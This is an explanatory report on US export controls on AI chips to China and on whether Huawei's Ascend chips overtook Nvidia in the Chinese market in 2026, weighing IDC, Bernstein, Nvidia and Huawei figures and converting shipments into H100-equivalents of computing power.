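# What Huawei's reported lead over Nvidia in China means for the US debate on chip export controls

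## What the United States controls, and what the controls were meant to do

Export controls require a company to get a licence from the government, which often refuses, before selling certain goods or technology abroad. The United States has applied them to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, since 2019, and to advanced AI chips bound for any buyer in China since October 2022. Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. In late September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Ascend had passed Nvidia in China. Whether such a lead counts against the controls depends on what they restrict and what officials wanted them to achieve.

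### AI chips and computing power

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs a very large number of calculations at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that these chips do AI work far better than the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers because most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel. The research group Epoch AI describes two core parts: a logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the logic die that hold data and pass it to the die at great speed. When the memory is too slow, the logic die sits idle.

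Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, the chips build a model by processing a huge body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. In inference, the chips run the finished model to answer requests. The model first processes the user's request, a stage called prefill that depends mostly on calculating speed. It then produces its answer in a stage called decode, when the chip must repeatedly read the weights from memory, so memory speed matters more. A chip with modest calculating power and fast memory can therefore serve inference well and still be a poor choice for training.

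The number of chips a developer can get limits how much research, training and inference it can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* divides developers' computing power among these three uses, and a company short of chips has to cut back on one to do more of another. A country's total computing power matters in the same way, but the number of chips is a poor measure of it because one model of chip may do several times the work of another.

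Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak operations per second ÷ H100's peak operations per second)

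Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a 2026 chip, performs about 1,000 trillion, so 100,000 of them count as about 51,000 H100-equivalents. The older Ascend 910C can't handle the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses for the comparison, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's.

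The result is a theoretical figure that leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the position of Huawei, whose programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Still, it corrects the largest error in a unit count, which treats weak and strong chips as equal and so can put a company in the lead even when it supplies far less computing power than a rival.

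### The layers of control

The oldest controls apply to Huawei as a company. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, placed Huawei on its list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. The listing took effect on 16 May 2019 and also covered 68 of Huawei's affiliates outside the United States, according to the Department of Commerce (2019). The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019) explained that suppliers needed a licence to send them any product, software or technology covered by US export rules, and that officials would presume against granting one.

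Huawei could still design its own processors and have them made in Taiwan. In 2020 the bureau closed this route by extending US rules to any company, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the most advanced in the world, relied heavily on American equipment, so it could no longer legally make Huawei's designs. Huawei came to depend on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

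The second layer covers finished AI chips and applies to all of China. The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for chips that exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The performance limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. For 8-bit numbers, that means 600 trillion operations a second, about three tenths of an H100's speed. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Exporters could apply for a licence, but officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial". *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the government's audit office (GAO), explains that this puts the burden on the applicant to justify an exception.

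Nvidia quickly found a gap in the controls, which required a licence only for chips that reached both the link-speed and processing-power thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cut the link speed of its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Their processing power could therefore stay above 4,800 without requiring a licence.

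The second version of the rule, released on 17 October 2023, dropped the link-speed test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence for a data-centre chip if its score reaches 4,800, or if its score reaches 1,600 and its "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. The bureau added the density test to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into a system as powerful as a few restricted ones. A chip with a score of 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's, avoids the strictest category only if its area is more than 270 square millimetres. For chips in a band just below these limits, the seller has to notify the government, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips for consumer use are exempt unless their score reaches 4,800.

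By the same arithmetic, Huawei's Ascend 950DT scores about 8,000. Under the 2023 rule, an American company would have needed a licence to sell an identical chip in China. The rule barred Nvidia from matching what Huawei can now offer in China, although Washington's decisions on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips in 2025 and 2026 reopened part of the market.

The 2023 rule also required a licence to supply controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, so they could no longer buy the chips freely through foreign subsidiaries. It did not stop them from renting access to the chips. The bureau noted reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad, but only asked for public comments on cloud services. A January 2025 rule was meant to restrict such remote access, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

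Chipmaking equipment forms the third layer. There is little point in refusing to sell a chip to a country that can buy the machines to make it, and the October 2022 rule dealt with both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the lines above which a Chinese factory counts as advanced:

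| Type of chip | A factory falls under the controls if it makes |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | Chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres, or below |
| DRAM (working memory) | Chips at 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND (storage memory) | Chips with 128 layers or more |

Chips with smaller nanometre figures are denser and generally faster. Officials presume they will refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, and decide case by case for factories owned by multinational companies. The rule also restricted the help that American citizens and residents could give such factories. In October 2023 the bureau added more types of equipment to the controls. That year the United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, both home to major makers of chipmaking equipment, to align their controls with its own.

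More gets past the controls on chipmaking tools than past the other controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that the United States bars sales to anyone in China of tools useful only for making advanced chips, but restricts the much larger group of general-purpose tools only for particular buyers and uses. The second restriction depends on the seller knowing who the customer is. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had kept buying through networks of shell companies. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so it passes each wafer through an older machine several times to make 7-nanometre processors for Huawei.

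The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) last, in December 2024. Earlier rules had covered the logic in AI chips but left memory largely unrestricted, and Chinese companies bought HBM in large quantities. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world supply. CSIS, a think tank, names Samsung as Huawei's most notable source. The new rule banned sales of advanced HBM to China, and it applied to the Korean companies because they make their memory with American equipment. Officials told CSIS that they meant to keep allowing sales of HBM2, a version from 2016, under strict checks, but not for use in AI chips.

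The controls both help and hurt Huawei. The limit on finished chips brings it customers by keeping its strongest competitor out of China. The limits on equipment, memory and foreign manufacturing restrict how many chips Huawei can make for those customers and how good the chips can be.

### What officials said they wanted

In public, the officials who wrote the rules spoke mostly about the Chinese military. In its 2022 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge, said his task was to keep sensitive technologies with military uses away from China's armed forces and security services. In the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), Commerce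 Secretary Gina Raimondo promised a "clear focus on military applications" and as little unintended effect on trade as possible.

The controls also served a wider ambition. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Under the new policy, according to GAO's summary of the speech, it would keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. That goal covers commercial AI as well as weapons, since both use the same chips. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to control chips that could train frontier AI models, because such models could improve the design of weapons and the conduct of war.

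Officials knew early on that the controls could help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that it had given a significant boost to China's own makers of materials. The bureau replied in October 2023 that Chinese companies might indeed try to fill "potential new voids in the market". It said that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make for itself, and that it would watch developments and adjust. The reply also implies a limit to the policy, because a control on a gateway item becomes much less effective once China can make a good substitute in quantity.

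### Four tests of success

These aims support at least four different tests, and people who argue over whether the controls worked often have different ones in mind.

| Test | The controls succeed if | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | China has less of it than it would have had without them | Chips that Chinese companies buy, make, smuggle or rent, in H100-equivalents |
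| AI models | Chinese developers improve their models more slowly | The gap between Chinese and American models over time |
| Chip industry | Huawei, SMIC and China's memory makers advance more slowly | Chip performance, manufacturing process and output |
| Market share | American companies keep their place in the Chinese market | Nvidia's sales and share in China |

The computing-power test has the firmest basis in the rules, which restrict chips directly and set limits in units of performance. The test on models has nearly as firm a basis, given what the bureau wrote about frontier training. On the chip industry, the 2022 announcement refers to restricting China's ability to "manufacture advanced semiconductors", and the Congressional Research Service lists slowing China's efforts to build a self-sufficient industry among the aims.

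Of the four tests, market share least reflects what officials set out to do. They wanted to spare ordinary trade, and CSIS lists continued sales of less advanced products among the strategic reasons for the controls' design. But when the government adopted a presumption of denial for licences to export the best AI chips, it chose to give up most sales of those chips. The argument for using market share as a test is that losing sales might do harm later. One commenter told the bureau that American companies reinvest Chinese revenue in research, and by 2025 some argued that selling more chips would keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers. None of the four tests measures Chinese military strength, which was the concern officials raised most often, and public evidence on that is much harder to find.

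The controls can fail on market share and still reduce the computing power sold in China, so Huawei's lead over Nvidia does not by itself show whether they have reduced it. Suppose, for illustration, that without controls Nvidia would sell chips equivalent to 90,000 H100s in China in a year and Huawei 10,000. With controls, Nvidia sells 10,000 and Huawei 20,000, which raises Huawei's share from 10% to 67%. The controls fail the market-share test, and if they caused Huawei's extra sales, they probably fail the chip-industry test too. But they pass the computing-power test, because the total sold in China is 70% lower. If Huawei instead sells 100,000, its share is 91% and China gets more computing power than it would have without the controls, so they fail the computing-power test as well.

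The example also shows why each test needs a baseline. Huawei sold more in both cases than it would have without controls, but this is known only because the example gives a figure for sales without controls, which nobody can observe in reality. In 2014, years before the controls, China set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry, so some of Huawei's growth would have come anyway.

Models are similarly hard to judge. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built a strong language model with Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until the 2023 rule took effect. The model looks like a failure of the controls on the second test, but it is better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of what Chinese developers can do without such chips.

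A ban can cut the computing power available in China this year, but it also reserves the market for Huawei, whose sales can fund the factories and software that make the ban matter less in five years. That trade may be acceptable to someone who cares most about the next few years of AI development, but not to someone who expects a long contest between two chip industries.

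## What was reported in autumn 2026, and whether Huawei was really ahead

### Xu's claim

Eric Xu made his claim at a press session during Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Accounts of it spread from late September, but 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, dates the session to 17 September 2026. 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), a long transcript published on 6 October by the business news site Huxiu, includes the question that prompted the claim. A journalist asked whether Huawei would sell its new Ascend 950 systems abroad, how large its share was in China, and what Xu thought of China's efforts to make its own chips. Xu replied that Huawei was far from meeting Chinese demand and had no general plan to expand overseas. He said Nvidia's market share in China was hard to measure, but that on the data Huawei could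 gather, Ascend "should already have passed Nvidia".

Xu worded this cautiously, using *yinggai*, which marks an inference and falls somewhere between "should" and "probably" in English. Huawei knows how many chips it has sold, so the uncertainty is in Nvidia's number. A competitor can see official sales much more easily than chips that arrive through middlemen or smugglers, and if Huawei missed many of those, its data would overstate its own position.

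Xu gave no percentage and did not say what period he meant or whether he was counting chips, revenue or computing power. A second Huxiu article, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), pointed out on 10 October that the transcript gave no share or counting method.

Xu did give one firm figure for Huawei's own sales. He said the company had delivered more than a thousand "SuperPoDs" built from the Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, but he did not specify over what period. Each SuperPoD links up to 384 chips so that they work as one computer. If all of them were full size, they contain more than 384,000 chips. That makes Huawei a very large supplier, but we can't tell who was ahead without a matching figure for Nvidia.

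Xu's claim was about sales, not the quality of Huawei's chips, and he conceded that Ascend still trailed its competitor. He said the Ascend 950PR, the first of the 2026 chips and mainly for inference, had reached the market only in modest numbers. Systems built on the 950DT, which Huawei intends for training, were still in testing, and he expected volume supply at the end of the year or early in 2027.

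### How a forecast became a result

The Chinese press soon dropped Xu's caveats. On 3 October another Ifeng article, *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (凤凰网, 2026), followed his remark by saying that Huawei now had 50% of the market and Nvidia 8%. It attributed the figures to unnamed institutions and to data from the conference. Huxiu's transcript contains neither figure.

Both figures match a forecast by Bernstein, an investment research firm. In January 2026 the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes reported Bernstein's view that the two companies had drawn level in 2025 (Li, *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*). Bernstein estimated that each had about 40% of the market that year and predicted 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia in 2026. By October this forecast, made when 2026 had barely begun, was being presented as a measurement of the year's market shares.

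The claim grew as it was repeated. DoNews' *95%到8%* (2026), an opinion column of 12 October, took its title from Nvidia's supposed fall from 95% to 8%. The 95% resembles a figure that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used for the company's share before the controls, most recently in a June interview quoted in the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The 8% is a broker's forecast, and nobody has shown that the two numbers measure the same thing. *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (2026), published by Ifeng (凤凰网) on 30 November, repeated Xu's remark as if it were recent. It also described Huawei's internal data as covering the whole market, although Xu had said that the data covered only what Huawei could count.

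### IDC's count of chips

Reuters obtained a much more detailed report by IDC, a market research firm, on the first half of 2026 and published its main figures in mid-October. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China between January and June, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. All suppliers together shipped 2.008 million, according to 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, so Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%.

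On this count Huawei was behind by 106,000 chips. But Nvidia's lead had been shrinking fast, as IDC's earlier figures for 2025 show. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story of 1 April, reported that suppliers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China that year. Nvidia accounted for some 2.2 million and Huawei for about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If IDC counted in the same way in both reports, subtraction gives a figure for each half-year:

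| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | about 1,210,000 | just over 300,000 | about 900,000 |
| July to December 2025 | about 990,000 | about 500,000 | about 490,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 | 106,000 |

Xu spoke eleven weeks after the end of the last period covered by IDC's figures. If both companies had continued on the same trends, Huawei would have passed Nvidia during the summer, so IDC's figures and Xu's claim could both be right. The October headlines that presented them as contradictory did not account for this difference in dates. A Southern Metropolis Daily article of 14 October, republished as 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), reported Xu's remark alongside the figures and described Huawei only as closing in on Nvidia.

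IDC's forecast implies a better second half of 2026 for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of accelerator Nvidia makes. IDC counts these separately from other accelerators, such as Huawei's. GPU shipments fell 26% in the first half to 991,000, while shipments of the other types rose almost 80% to 1.016 million and overtook GPUs for the first time. For the whole year, IDC predicted that GPU shipments would fall only 9%. Some of the improvement could come from Chinese GPU makers, so we can't infer from the forecast what would happen to Nvidia.

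IDC's numbers can also be used to check Bernstein's. IDC expected total shipments to grow by 19% in 2026, to roughly 4.8 million chips. The 678,000 chips Nvidia shipped in the first half alone would be 14% of that, so Nvidia could not finish the year at Bernstein's 8% of units even if it sold nothing after June. To reach 50%, Huawei would need to ship about 1.8 million chips in the second half, more than three times as many as in the first. Either Bernstein's forecast was well off or Bernstein was measuring something other than the number of chips.

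IDC and Bernstein may also disagree about 2025 because they measure different things. IDC's count gives Nvidia 55% and Huawei about 20%, while Bernstein has them nearly tied. These figures would be consistent if Bernstein's shares are based on revenue and the average Ascend sold for about 2.7 times as much as the average Nvidia card. That is possible, because Nvidia's total may include many cheap cards. The press reports that repeat Bernstein's percentages don't give the unit of measurement, so this explanation is a guess.

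The largest uncertainty in IDC's figures is which products made up its 678,000 Nvidia chips. Ifeng's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (13 October 2026) noted that IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's most advanced chips, neither of which it can legally sell in China. If the count includes them, IDC is tracking at least part of the smuggled supply. If it doesn't, more than 678,000 Nvidia chips reached China, and Huawei's position relative to Nvidia was weaker than the published shares suggest.

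### What Nvidia itself sold

Nvidia's accounts suggest a far weaker position in China than IDC's count does. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion worldwide, and H200s sold to Chinese customers under American licences brought in less than 1% of that, as Huxiu reports. Those sales were therefore worth less than $890 million. Washington had allowed small quantities of the chip into China since February, but Nvidia had not managed to sell all it was permitted to. Its forecast for the following quarter included no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

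Huawei was earning considerably more than Nvidia. The Financial Times, quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, estimated from orders that Huawei's AI chips could bring in about $12 billion in 2026, or $3 billion in an average quarter. Wccftech's headline misstated the newspaper's forecast of at least 60% growth in sales as a 60% share of the market. The $12 billion is less certain than Nvidia's reported revenue because most of it depended on orders for the 950PR, which Xu said in September was available only in modest numbers. Even if Huawei earned only half the forecast, it would still take in more per quarter than Nvidia earned from its licensed H200s.

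Rising prices also make revenue an imperfect guide to how many chips Huawei supplied. Reuters reported that the price of a 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, according to Huxiu, mainly because memory had become more expensive. When the price rises by a third, revenue also rises by a third even if Huawei sells the same number of chips.

Huang has gone further and said that Nvidia's share of direct sales in China is nearly zero. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the remark in May 2026 and dated it to 30 April 2025. The year is probably a slip, since Nvidia shipped more than a million accelerators in China in the first half of 2025 by IDC's count. Direct sales also exclude chips that Nvidia sells to a company in a third country and that a middleman then takes to China. Gasgoo's *Beyond Nvidia's "Wall" Lies a Blue Ocean for Domestic Chips?* described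 such grey-market shipments in May 2026 as one of the main alternatives for Chinese buyers, along with computing power in data centres abroad. Huang also has a commercial reason to stress the loss, because he wants Washington to relax the controls.

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported on a survey of buyers in which domestic chips made up 30% of Chinese companies' accelerator budgets, a share the companies planned to raise to 46% (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*). If 30% is right for the market as a whole, foreign suppliers were still receiving most of the money, and Huawei's share must have been smaller than 30%. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts unless much of the spending went through resellers or on chips outside China, or the surveyed companies were not typical.

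The main sources therefore differ in more than their results:

| Source | Period | What it measures | Nvidia | Huawei | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, reported April 2026 | 2025 | Accelerator cards | 55% | about 20% | Not stated |
| IDC, reported October 2026 | January to June 2026 | Accelerators | 34% | 28% | Not stated |
| Bernstein, January 2026 | 2025 | Unclear in press reports | about 40% | about 40% | Not stated |
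| Bernstein, January 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Unclear in press reports | 8% | 50% | Not stated |
| Huang, probably April 2026 | Time of speaking | Nvidia's direct sales | nearly 0% | No figure | Excluded |
| Xu, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Behind Huawei | Ahead of Nvidia | Probably undercounted |

None of these measures computing power, which is what the export controls restrict.

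### Who supplied more computing power

Epoch AI, which models Huawei's output, estimates that the average Ascend chip of 2026 provides 0.59 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 572,000 chips that IDC says Huawei shipped in the first half of the year supplied roughly 337,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's total depends almost entirely on which chips it shipped. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US limits, performs only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. The H200 performs about as many as an H100. If IDC's 678,000 Nvidia chips were a mixture of these two, the possible totals run from less than a third of Huawei's to twice as much:

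| Assumed make-up of Nvidia's 678,000 chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 337,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All H20s | about 102,000 | Huawei far ahead |
| 10% H200s, the rest H20s | about 159,000 | Huawei ahead by about two to one |
| 41% H200s, the rest H20s | about 337,000 | Level |
| All H200s | about 678,000 | Nvidia ahead by two to one |

If s is the proportion of H200s, the computing power of the average Nvidia chip equals s + 0.15 × (1 − s) H100-equivalents. The two companies tie when this is 337,000 ÷ 678,000, or about 0.50, which gives an s of about 0.41. So Nvidia supplied more computing power only if more than about 277,000 of its chips were H200s or something similar.

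Official sales fall far short of this. If an H200 sold for $25,000, revenue below $890 million would mean fewer than 36,000 chips in the quarter to July. Even if Nvidia sold as many in the previous quarter, the total would be at most 71,000, about a tenth of the Nvidia chips IDC counted. (The two quarters run from late January to late July, so they don't match IDC's half-year exactly.) If the rest of the Nvidia chips were H20s, Huawei supplied about twice as much computing power as Nvidia.

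This estimate is least certain about the other 600,000 or so chips. They might have been H20s from existing stocks, or weaker cards that need no licence, and in either case Huawei was comfortably ahead. But they might also have included large numbers of restricted chips that middlemen brought into China. Nvidia would have needed about 200,000 smuggled H200s on top of the licensed ones to match Huawei, or fewer if the smuggled chips were newer models. If, for illustration, each B200 or B300 counted as two H100s, about 127,000 of them would be enough even without any H200s.

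The estimate for Huawei is uncertain too. Epoch AI's figure of 0.59 H100-equivalents per chip is an average for all of 2026, when Huawei was moving from the 910C to the 950 series, and the chips it shipped before July may have had a different average. To match Huawei, Nvidia would need H200s to make up 32% of its shipments if that average was 0.5, or 62% if it was 0.8. Licensed sales are far below both levels.

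Measuring chips by peak operations per second also overstates Huawei's practical advantage. Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed but left it with faster memory than the H100, so it delivers much more than 15% of an H100's performance in the decode stage of inference. Huawei's less mature software narrows the gap further. For companies that mainly run finished models, a two-to-one lead on paper could be much smaller in practice.

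### Which lead the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that Huawei earned more from AI chips in China than Nvidia did from its licensed H200 sales. This would be true even if Huawei fell well short of its revenue forecast. It's also the easiest comparison for a competitor to make, which may be what Xu meant when he referred to the data Huawei could count. But it leaves out the Nvidia chips that reached China by other routes, which matter for estimating how much computing power Chinese companies have.

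Huawei probably also supplied more new computing power within China in the first half of 2026. This conclusion assumes that most of the Nvidia chips in IDC's count were weak ones, and reliable evidence of large-scale smuggling could overturn it. Nvidia still led in the number of chips through June. Huawei may well have passed it by the time Xu spoke, but IDC's published figures stop too early to confirm this.

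The evidence that Huawei dominated the market is weaker. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put Chinese suppliers' combined share above half in July, but Huawei was only one of those suppliers. Southern Metropolis Daily, which saw IDC's data, reported 133,000 chips from Alibaba's T-Head in the first half of the year and between 50,000 and 100,000 each from Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads. Forecasts for Chinese suppliers as a group are easy to mistake for forecasts about Huawei, and they vary widely. On 8 October Morgan Stanley estimated that China would supply 45% of its own AI chips in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected 90%, twice Morgan Stanley's figure for 2026.

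Recent sales also don't show which chips Chinese developers mostly use. Data centres keep accelerators for years, and Nvidia had a long head start. By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped about 2.9 million in China between January 2025 and June 2026 alone, compared with Huawei's 1.4 million. Huawei could outsell Nvidia for some time before it had as many chips installed.

The case for a Huawei lead is weakest in training the most advanced models. Digitimes reported in July that Nvidia was still ahead there, and Xu's timetable is consistent with that. He expected many Chinese developers to train models on the 950DT from 2027, once Huawei could supply it in volume.

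## Why Nvidia's share fell and Huawei's rose

Washington limited what Nvidia could sell in China, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and Huawei increased its output and improved its software. These changes happened over the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate. By IDC's counts, roughly two thirds of the change in Nvidia's lead over Huawei between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 came from Nvidia's decline, and the rest from Huawei's growth. The explanation therefore has to focus mainly on why Nvidia sold less.

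### The H20 ban and its reversal

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, the most important of which became the H20. In February 2024, Gordon (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some Chinese companies no longer thought these chips were much better than cheaper domestic ones, such as Huawei's. The South China Morning Post reported that Huang had told investors Nvidia now faced "a lot more competition in China", and the newspaper expected Huawei to take over the market.

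The US export rules of 2022 and 2023 left Nvidia selling worse products in China and gave Huawei an opening, but Nvidia stayed dominant for years. In the first half of 2025, it still outsold Huawei there four to one, by IDC's count.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which in practice stopped its sale. Nvidia warned that its revenue forecast for the quarter to July would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions, as Fortune (2025) reported. This is the clearest measure of what US policy alone cost the company, because Beijing had not yet told companies to stop buying. Nvidia had a reason to stress its losses, but it made the estimate for investors.

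The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it that it would get licences, according to Wccftech. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had played a significant part in the rise of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. In August the administration made the reversal conditional on Nvidia handing over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. At the end of that month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that a "select number" of Chinese customers had their licences. Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them, and it and the administration had not completed the revenue agreement.

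Beijing intervened before Nvidia's sales could recover. It banned certain Nvidia chips on 17 September 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). The next day Huawei, which had long kept its chip business secret, published a plan for several years of new Ascend chips.

### Permission to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This was a much larger concession than the return of the H20, because the H200 performs more than six times as many operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the terms on 13 January. Officials would now consider applications for the H200, AMD's rival MI325X and similar chips case by case. An exporter had to show that:

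- the sale would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers
- the Chinese buyer had procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product's performance and security.

The US government also took a larger cut from the H200 than it had wanted from the H20. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China go first to the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

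David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the case for these sales. According to a February 2026 summary by Firstpost, the administration believed that shipping advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up. This could work only if Beijing let the chips in.

For months hardly any H200s arrived. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March Huang said that Nvidia had received licences and was restarting production. By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export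 controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported.

One obstacle was that the US and Chinese governments had set contradictory conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that US officials required Chinese customers to use their Nvidia chips only inside China. Beijing had told the same companies to keep Nvidia chips for their operations abroad. A company could not obey both, and the H200s got stuck at customs.

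### Beijing's import approvals

Beijing began to relent in July 2026, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total for all of them might stay below 200,000. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that the companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

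ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 10,000 H200s in the summer, although Washington had cleared each of them to buy up to 100,000. Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, which relayed a Financial Times report in August, said purchases needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

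Regulators said companies could use the chips in Hong Kong, which may have been a way around the contradictory conditions because the city is part of China but has its own customs territory. But Hong Kong had too few data centres and too little spare power to take large numbers of them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources.

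Licensed sales to China brought Nvidia little revenue. In the quarter to July, licensed H200s accounted for less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Now Finance's *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因* (2026) gives for the quarter. Nvidia halted these shipments in November. Even the October quarter, the best for these sales, brought in less than a third of the $8 billion that Nvidia said it was losing to US restrictions in mid-2025.

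If each H200 sold for $25,000, then $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia therefore can't have recorded most of that stockpile as sales to China during the quarter. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers, so much of the stockpile may still have belonged to Nvidia or its distributors.

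### Why Beijing refused chips its companies wanted

China turned the H200 away even though it did not have enough chips. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, said in June 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Eric Xu admitted in September that Huawei was far from meeting that demand. Beijing limited imports to build a stronger chip industry, and accepted a shortage of computing power in the meantime.

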